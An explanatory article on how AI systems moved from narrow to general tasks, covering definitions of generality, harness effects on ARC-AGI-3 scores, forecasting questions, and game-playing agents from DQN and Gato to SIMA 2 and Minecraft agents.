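# How fast AI has moved from narrow to general tasks, and how forecasters should read the change

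## What narrow and general mean for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they do a task and in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system is trained for one task or one closely defined family of tasks, such as playing Go or transcribing speech. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task without retraining for each. In the mid-2010s, most of the results that made headlines came from narrow systems. As of October 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, draft documents and play video games that nobody built it to play. How fast that change came, and how much forecasters should infer from it, depends a good deal on what "general" means, and researchers use the word for several properties.

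A common starting point is a Google DeepMind scheme, proposed by Meredith Morris and colleagues in 2023, that rates depth and breadth separately. It defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the scheme's usual example of depth without breadth, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which is rated "Virtuoso Narrow AI", one grade below superhuman. They would replace the two-way split between narrow and general with five degrees, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

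### Three properties that share one name

Sometimes "general" describes a learning method. In 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned 49 Atari games with one algorithm, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely). The algorithm was general, but each network it produced was narrow because it was trained from scratch on a single game. The network that had learned Pong, for example, was of no use for Breakout.

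"General" can also describe a single trained model that covers many tasks, all of which it was trained on. A well-known example is DeepMind's Gato, which used one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato was trained on 604 tasks.

"General" can also describe success on a task that the model was not trained for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the organization ARC Prize, comes without instructions, so a player has to figure out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games under one test set-up.

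Gato shows the trade-offs of the middle property and how hard it is to define precisely. Reed and colleagues turned words, image patches, button presses and joint torques into one long sequence of numbers, and trained a network to predict the next number wherever that number stood for text or an action. At test time, by default, they first showed the model a recorded success on the same task. Most of the game data came from specialist agents, and on Atari these single-task agents still outscored Gato, which had been trained to copy them. The number of tasks Gato could do also depends on what score counts as success. Its training included 45 simulated robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. It passed 50% of the expert's score on 44 of them, 80% on 35, and 90% on three.

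These properties are easy to confuse. DeepMind's Dreamer, another reinforcement-learning system, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game for nine days, without human demonstrations. *Nature* published the paper in April 2025, and Shibu (2025) covered the result in *Google's AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft*, under a headline that wrongly included the words "Without Being Trained on the Game". The result is good evidence about a learning method but very little evidence about what a trained model does with a game it has never played.

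*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the classic argument for why unfamiliar tasks matter. People learn chess using abilities that would also help them learn many other things, so observers infer broad ability from a person's skill at chess. This inference fails for a program, because its developers can produce skill at a known task with enough data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore sorts systems by how far they generalize. At the low end, a classifier that has seen many photographs of cats and dogs can classify new ones. Further up, a household robot can make coffee in a kitchen that neither it nor its designers have seen. At the top, a system can handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019, Chollet thought that only living things could do this.

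Chollet grants that task performance is the right measure when the task is all anyone wants. A forecaster asking whether AI will do a firm's bookkeeping can rely on it, even if the system's skill comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. But task performance isn't enough to forecast how soon systems will manage a task nobody has listed yet.

In practice, "did not train for" comes in degrees. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff, though the model had presumably read plenty about the first Slay the Spire. The four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon that finished Minecraft in October 2026 are an even less clear case. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu gave them no instructions on how to play, but state in *A team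 of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) that the model knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. The run is therefore evidence that a general-purpose model can use what it has read to act competently for a day, not that it can learn an unknown game.

### Why nobody can simply count the tasks

Gato's count of 604 tasks depends heavily on how tasks were divided. Reed and colleagues' table lists 254 tasks for DM Lab, a 3D environment for navigation and vision, and one for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. One suite of simulated bodies appears twice, first with 30 tasks and then with 28 that use pixels as input. The control tasks add up to 596, and the eight text and image datasets would bring the total to 604. If so, all the web pages, books, news articles and code in the training text counted as one task, the same as Sokoban.

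Minecraft has the same problem. Defeating the Ender Dragon, the nearest thing the game has to an ending, is one goal, but Faldor and colleagues divide it into 13 steps. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides it into 24 milestones, 10 of which also belong to the shorter job of mining a diamond. The Gemini agents wrote 2,783 programs on the way to the dragon, each doing a small piece of work that could be called a task.

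None of these counts is wrong. Anyone can split a task into parts or merge several under one name, and there's no principled place to stop. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and Thorarensen complained that the field trains and tests on tasks without a theory of how to classify them. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) listed task breadth, composition and decomposition among the concepts that still needed work.

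A decade later regulators ran into the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, so regulators need a way to identify those models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call a precise list of the required tasks "not feasible". As a proxy, they ask whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess model trained with ten times that much computation doesn't qualify because it can't generate any of these. A speech transcriber trained with as much computation as the chess model meets both conditions, but the Commission excludes it because it can only transcribe. Borderline cases therefore still depend on the range of tasks a model can do.

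Generality has no unit of measurement, so researchers mostly use substitutes. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Chollet notes that benchmarks give everyone the same test set, that other groups can reproduce the results, and that repeat runs are inexpensive. Their weakness as a measure of generality is that developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them, and he argues that adding more known tasks doesn't help. It would help to use held-out tasks, which are kept out of training to test whether learning carries over, and which developers preferably don't know either.

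Milestones suit long tasks, where a single pass or fail would hide most of the progress. Milestone counts compare systems well only when the systems are scored on the same list, as the thirteen steps and 24 milestones suggest. A third workaround is to measure task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. This puts very different tasks on one scale, but the scale measures only length, so a model that can handle a day-long programming task may be very poor at hour-long tasks of another kind.

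A few groups prefer to list abilities rather than tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into broad and narrow abilities and combines a system's results into a score from 0% to 100%. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of a human mind.) *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own taxonomy. This approach bases the list on psychology, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the abilities and how much weight to give each.

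### Harness and interface

A published score almost always depends on more than the model. An agent is an AI system that acts in repeated steps towards a goal and sees the result of each step. It needs software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, that provides tools, memory and a way to act. The interface is what the system receives and how it acts, such as screen pixels and key presses, or text and program code.

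Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue on philosophical grounds in *Extended Intelligence* that the disposition to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare it to a battery, a wire and a bulb socket, which can light a bulb only when all three are put together. The power to light bulbs therefore belongs to the whole arrangement. This is a sensible way to read test results, even for someone who doesn't accept it as an account of intelligence.

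ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at best 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same ARC-AGI-3 games. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score.

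OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game from scratch. Retaining the reasoning and summarizing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs on Astra showed a similar effect.

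ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large jump from 7.8%, and forecasters who want the trend between models should use it.

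The interface affects results at least as much. The Gemini agents in Minecraft never saw the screen. They wrote short JavaScript programs and read text listing the exact blocks around them, including those behind solid rock, while a ready-made plugin planned their walking routes. According to t3n's *Neuer KI-Agent von Deepmind setzt auf Gemini und lernt in virtuellen Videospiel-Welten*, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 takes in a game's pixels frame by frame and has to work out the right actions from them. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. It is true that an AI finished Minecraft, but someone who had forecast an AI doing so with a human player's view of the game could fairly say that it hasn't happened yet.

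### What a forecast is made of

Because of such disputes, a usable forecast starts with a question and a resolution rule, which sets in advance what counts as a yes, who decides doubtful cases and which date applies. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, shows how detailed such a rule must be. A single system must pass a particular kind of Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

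The question's detailed rules address most of the problems above. The system has to play from visual inputs with standard controls, which fixes the interface. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, which limits how much of its skill can come from practice on the test. It must be unified enough to, for example, explain its answers, which rules out four narrow systems packaged together. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question resolves to the date the system was first publicly described. Rules this exact can also fail to capture what people care about. For example, a model that transforms office work won't settle the question if it never learns to play Montezuma's Revenge.

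Metaculus later renamed the target "weakly general AI". At the end of August 2025, the combined forecast on its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027, meaning an even chance of arrival before or after that day. The middle half of the probability ran from 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030. The forecast also gives probabilities for fixed dates, such as 75% by June 2030, and it put 2.3% beyond the year 2200. A news story that quotes only the median leaves out this uncertainty, which spans about four and a half years for the middle half of the probability alone.

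Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. One checks it by grouping forecasts that share a probability and counting how many of the events happened. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, seven happening would be a perfect match, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see anywhere from five to nine about 92% of the time, so ten events are weak evidence of calibration. With a hundred events, the comparable range narrows to roughly 62 to 78. Intervals can be checked the same way. A forecaster's middle 50% intervals should contain the true answer about half the time, and if they contain it in only two cases out of twenty, they are too narrow. These calculations assume that the events are independent, but questions about AI often aren't, because one unexpectedly good model can resolve several of them in the same week.

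### Timeline, 2015 to October 2026

- 2015: DeepMind publishes a system that learns 49 Atari games, with a separate network for each.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo defeats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- 2019: DeepMind's AlphaStar beats 99.8% of ranked human players at StarCraft II, according to t3n.
- 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model that attempts new text tasks from a few examples in its prompt.
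- May 2022: Reed and colleagues present Gato, one network trained on 604 tasks.
- April 2025: *Nature* publishes the Dreamer result, diamonds in Minecraft without human data, as Shibu reports.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness.
- October 2026: Faldor and colleagues report that four Gemini 4 Argon agents have defeated Minecraft's Ender Dragon.

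## Video games other than Minecraft

AI researchers like games because scoring is automatic and a program can play a game thousands of times at little cost. Between 2013 and 2026, the systems they tested went from learning one game at a time to working out how to play games that nobody had explained to them. But the early and late results aren't directly comparable, because the systems' inputs and controls changed several times.

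### One trained system per game

Before 2013, the best-known success of reinforcement learning was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers came to think that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice help a program explore. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recount this history before presenting an agent that learned seven Atari games with one method. They called its network a deep Q-network, or DQN. It had access to the screen, changes in the score, a signal that the game was over and the list of legal actions, and it learned like this:

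1. A program shrinks the screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images, so the stack also shows how things move.
2. A neural network takes in the stack and outputs one number for each available action. Depending on the game there are between 4 and 18 actions. The number, called a Q-value, estimates the total reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less.
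3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number and sometimes acts at random. Every action is random at the start of training, and one in ten is random after a million frames.
4. The agent stores each step (what was on screen, what it did, how the score changed, what came next) in a memory that holds the latest million frames.
5. Training repeatedly draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network's estimates. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so learning from them in order would be inefficient and could become unstable.

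The adjustment in the last step moves the old estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s′* is the next screen, and *γ* is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose an action earned 1 point, the network estimates the value of the best next action at 5, and the discount is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so if the network's estimate for the original action was 4, training raises it. Early targets are poor because the 5 is itself an estimate. But the points come from the game, and over many updates the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the points they led to.

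Mnih and colleagues trained DQN for ten million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. They used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. So that the same settings would work across games, they counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 during training, which meant the size of a reward made no difference. DeepMind's 2015 version applied the same approach to 49 games.

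The method depends on the score changing often enough to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and random button presses almost never produce such a series. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, substantially improved results on this game and on Private Eye by starting the agent from points that human players had reached, so people did part of the exploration. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020, with a system that added a controller to manage learning in the different games. Going from seven games to 57 therefore took about seven years, and even then researchers trained each game's player separately.

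The other famous systems of those years were very strong but not much broader. AlphaGo (2016) learned from records of human experts' games and combined its networks with a search through possible moves, which the simple, fully known rules of Go make practical. AlphaZero (2017) dropped the human games and learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. The method was more general, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game. AlphaStar learned StarCraft II by copying human replays and then playing against versions of itself. It received lists of units and their properties instead of pixels, and DeepMind trained separate agents for the game's three races. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. It also read the state of the game as numbers, and the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Each trained network's inputs and outputs fitted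 only one game, so it couldn't even have started a different one.

### One network for many tasks

DeepMind's Gato (2022) removed that obstacle by turning every input and output into the same kind of sequence. Reed and colleagues averaged its score over 50 attempts on each task, using a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of the specialist agent for that task. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

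Comparisons with people are easier to interpret than a percentage of a specialist's score. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 games in its main Atari set and at least doubled that score on 11. Reed and colleagues also trained a version on Atari alone, which beat human scores on 44 games. Training on many kinds of tasks therefore seems to have lowered Gato's Atari performance quite a lot at its size, although they thought a larger network might close the gap with the specialists. The loss was smaller on the hardest level of BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles, where Gato scored 75%, against 77% and 90% for two systems trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations.

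Reed and colleagues limited Gato to 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, because a larger model would have been too slow to control a real robot arm. Gato could process only 1,024 tokens (units of input or output) at a time, so the demonstration that opened each test could fill its entire context window. They hoped Gato could learn games outside the 604 tasks it was trained on from a little extra data, but they did not claim it could play them without that data.

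### Acting from the screen in many 3D games

Google DeepMind's SIMA project moved to commercial 3D games and gave the agent the same interface as a human player, with pixels as input and keyboard and mouse actions as output. The first version followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reported that the agent's basic skills carried over to games it had not trained on, but that it still could not perform many skills and tasks.

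For the second version, described in *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast general-purpose model. They trained it further on recordings of people playing, mixed with ordinary text and image data so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities. A larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small number of the recordings. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3.

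On new tasks within those games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. But the tasks were short, and the players had the same time limits as the agent, some of only three seconds. People did better without the limits. The agent remained clearly weaker at combat and at gathering resources. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, means crouching downwind, striking quickly and often chasing the animal when it bolts.

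The held-out games are more relevant to generality. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that reached early access in June 2024. The other was Minecraft, where the test covered 50 kinds of task, each with 15 different starting worlds. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, the first SIMA completed only two kinds of task, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. A kind of task could count as completed even if the agent failed in some of its starting worlds, so 26 out of 50 should not be read as a 52% success rate.

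The SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial generalization is approaching that of a human newcomer, but warns against reading much into the direct comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to fail because it explored badly. A bigger difference is that the human players stopped being beginners after two or three tasks, which is why the team counted only first attempts, while SIMA 2 needed another round of training to improve comparably.

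The team built a version of that process. One Gemini model proposed tasks in ASKA, another graded videos of SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the graded attempts. In a trial with a fixed list of tasks, it eventually scored above 50, the threshold for success, on all of them. By then, however, ASKA was no longer a held-out game, and the grades came from a model in the same family as SIMA 2, though the team had tuned the grading instructions to agree with human preferences.

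The team also tested Gemini without any gameplay training. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Pro model at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. In 2025, a model that could describe a game very well still couldn't control it from pixels in real time. Adding that ability weakened the model in other areas. By the end of training, SIMA 2's scores were 8.4% lower than the original model's on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, but the drop in science is large.

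### General-purpose models in commercial games

By mid-2026, general-purpose models were finishing some commercial games without any such conversion. OpenAI lists several results for GPT-5.6 Sol, each with its own harness. Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images of the game, whereas David Hershey's 2025 project, in which Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon, also gave the model information from the game's internal state. Sol beat the card game Slay the Spire through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using ordinary computer controls. It also completed the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player rewrites the rules.

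These results are hard to weigh. Most come from public streams or individual users, and OpenAI cited them in a post arguing that a benchmark had underrated its model. The list includes successes but not the number of failed attempts. Pokémon and Slay the Spire also have a huge number of guides and walkthroughs online.

The results in Slay the Spire and Pokémon don't contradict untuned Gemini Pro's 7.0% in 3D games, even ignoring the months of progress in between. Slay the Spire and Pokémon's battles are turn-based, so a model can think for a minute before each move. In Valheim, a deer would be gone by then. The SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite over a more capable Gemini model because the agent has to respond quickly.

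Research outside games also suggests that timing is becoming a bigger obstacle than using a screen. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave one Gemini-based agent a screen, keyboard and mouse and entered it in four academic competitions, with tasks such as finding a route through a 3D building or marking the drawer handle in a 3D scan. It placed first, second, third and sixth. When they replaced the screen with text commands, some scores rose and others fell, by four points at most. The agent relied on software built separately for each competition, and in two of them specialized models inside that software drew the precise outlines. In all four, the environment stayed still while the agent decided what to do.

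### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 removes the help that models get from guides and similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo action and the option to select a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the goal. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

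Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished the first time they saw it. The common claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is based on this selection, and it doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates from the official play logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. In the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto puts reliable human performance above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the logs.

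The scoring rewards economy as well as success. For each completed level, the official scorer calculates

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the median number among first-time human players who finished the level (the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players finished). An unfinished level scores zero. This is the formula as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum, so the *VISTA* version is probably the right one.

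An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third, so a player who finishes only the first three can get at most 40%. The total score is ambiguous because a system could get about 50% either by finishing every level with 40% more actions than the human baseline or by playing half the games perfectly and failing the rest.

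All the leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%, measured against the second-best of the ten human players. ARC Prize then moved to the less demanding human baseline described above, and its April version lists Opus first with 0.50%, but differences this small mean very little.

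Narrow systems had done better in a preview competition that ARC Prize ran in the summer of 2025 with three hidden games. The winning entry, which scored 12.58%, was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions were likely to change the image, then explored as many of them as possible. The games and conditions differed from those of the 2026 release, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a fairly simple exploration program was competitive with or ahead of the best general-purpose models on this kind of task until well into 2026.

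Scores on the Standard harness then rose quickly. Alberto gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He remarked at that point that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

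It is unclear how much of Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a general ability to figure out new games. ARC Prize attributes the lead to better reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained on similar puzzles without seeing the private ones. Some outside evidence suggests a narrower gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

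A similar suspicion arose with an earlier ARC benchmark. While testing Gemini 3 on it, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt didn't include it. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of this kind of preparation but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% probably reflects familiarity with the type of puzzle, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

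### Astra's two scores

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Whether the higher score is legitimate depends on what kind of help the harness gives. Some harnesses contain the solution strategy, and success with them is largely the work of the people who designed them. ARC Prize's paper describes a Duke University harness developed on three public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of another game, but left the score at 0% on a further game.

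According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on. The Provider Adapter seems to meet that standard, since it keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a harsher view, that Astra's record scores rest on heavy prompt optimization, but this doesn't match ARC Prize's description of the adapter. A stronger objection is that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, which makes it harder to compare companies.

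ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before answering, and the results say more than the two headline scores:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because the model then has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its own notes. It lost anything it didn't write down, though its notes could be very good. Astra invented a compressed shorthand in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded where the player was, what it carried and which way it faced.

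In the bottom two rows, Astra oddly did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With reasoning switched off, the model may do its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward, while at the "low" setting some of that working is hidden and discarded. If so, this supports the view that memory accounts for most of the gap. The 61-point difference at "none" also suggests that preserving hidden reasoning isn't the only thing that helps, since there should be very little of it to preserve. The handling of long histories probably accounts for much of that difference.

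So the model can work out these games, and the lower score mostly reflects how badly it performs when it loses its earlier reasoning. That is still a weakness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where choosing what to remember is part of the task. Comparisons can also mislead when the scores come from different games. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had tested Sol on the easier public games and with its own harness, not the one used for Opus 5.

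With the Provider Adapter at the "max" setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the benchmark's designers, who had expected before the launch that an AI might solve a game and still need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize now says the pattern is nearly binary, with a leading model either failing to grasp the mechanics or grasping them and playing about as efficiently as a person. A squared efficiency score exaggerates the change from one to the other. A model that has almost understood a game scores close to zero on its later levels, and a modest improvement can then move it most of the way to full marks.

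The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while human testers cost ARC Prize roughly $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what made the 3D games hard. Its games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and change only when the player acts. A perfect score therefore can't show whether Astra could catch the deer in Valheim.

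## Agents trained to play Minecraft

Minecraft has much of what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. The game keeps running at 20 steps a second whether or not the player acts, monsters attack, and a single job can take thousands of actions. The 3D world is made of blocks, each a metre wide, which players can break, carry and place elsewhere. More than 350 recipes turn raw materials into tools and other items. The game has no set goal, so researchers had to choose one, usually mining a diamond.

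### Why a diamond

Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and a player needs at least an iron pickaxe to extract one. Someone who starts with nothing gets there like this:

1. Hit a tree until it yields logs, then make planks, sticks and a crafting table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table and mine cobblestone with it.
3. Make a stone pickaxe and mine iron ore.
4. Build a furnace from cobblestone and smelt the ore into iron ingots.
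5. Make an iron pickaxe and dig down to look for diamonds.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at the game's own pace. Researchers usually count 12 items along the way.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so small failure rates compound. An agent that succeeds at each of twelve steps 95% of the time completes the chain in 54% of attempts, but at 80% per step it completes the chain in only 7%. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which presents a Minecraft agent, gives the same reason why every sub-task has to be reliable.

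Getting started is also hard because, as in Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns almost no reward. To chop a single log with the normal controls, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance of doing this by random pressing at one half to the power of 60, or about one in 10¹⁸. Each attempt begins with an empty inventory at a random spot in a newly generated world, so an agent can't memorize a route. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), the proposal for a contest on this task, lists rare rewards and long time spans as the two main challenges.

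### The 2019 competition

The 2019 MineRL competition took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and drew more than 1,000 registered participants and 662 submissions. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organizers gave every team a large collection of recorded human play. They also made the interface fairly forgiving. An agent received a small image and a list of the relevant items it held, and it could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu.

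The computing limits were much stricter. Thirteen teams reached the final round, where the organizers trained each team's program from scratch for six days on at most 8 million frames, about 110 hours of play. They changed the game's textures and actions so that a program tuned to the familiar version would have little advantage. They also banned hand-written rules, such as switching to a new behaviour after collecting a certain number of logs.

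No team obtained a diamond. The winner, CDS, reached the second-to-last prerequisite, which in the usual order is the iron ingot. Human data seems to have helped a great deal. The second-placed team trained only on recordings of human play and averaged 42 points, with the reward roughly doubling for each further item. A team that used reinforcement learning and no human data averaged 8 points.

The result shows only what 2019 methods could do with 110 hours of play, not that they were incapable of mining diamonds. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 two groups reported that their agents obtained diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, again with simplified controls. One of these groups had developed CDS's winning method.

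### Learning from other people's videos

The web has an enormous amount of Minecraft footage, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues found a way to fill in the missing information:

1. Contractors played Minecraft while software recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. The team used about 2,000 hours of this to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is a fairly easy problem. If a tree trunk breaks between two frames, for example, the player was probably holding the attack button. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings that it hadn't trained on.
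2. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered out footage with overlays or from other game modes. The model then labelled the remaining 70,000 hours with its best guess at every action.
3. A network with half a billion parameters learned to predict a player's next action from the frames so far. This is imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy recorded human actions.
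4. The team trained the network further on videos of people starting new worlds, since these show the early steps most often.
5. Reinforcement learning came last. A smaller version of the network played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes and earned rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour helped it retain skills that it would need only later, such as using a furnace.

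Neither kind of learning worked well on its own. After the third step, the agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning never learned to collect logs reliably. With all five steps, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute episodes, mined a diamond in almost 20% and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for people given the same goal and time limit were 57%, 15% and 12%.

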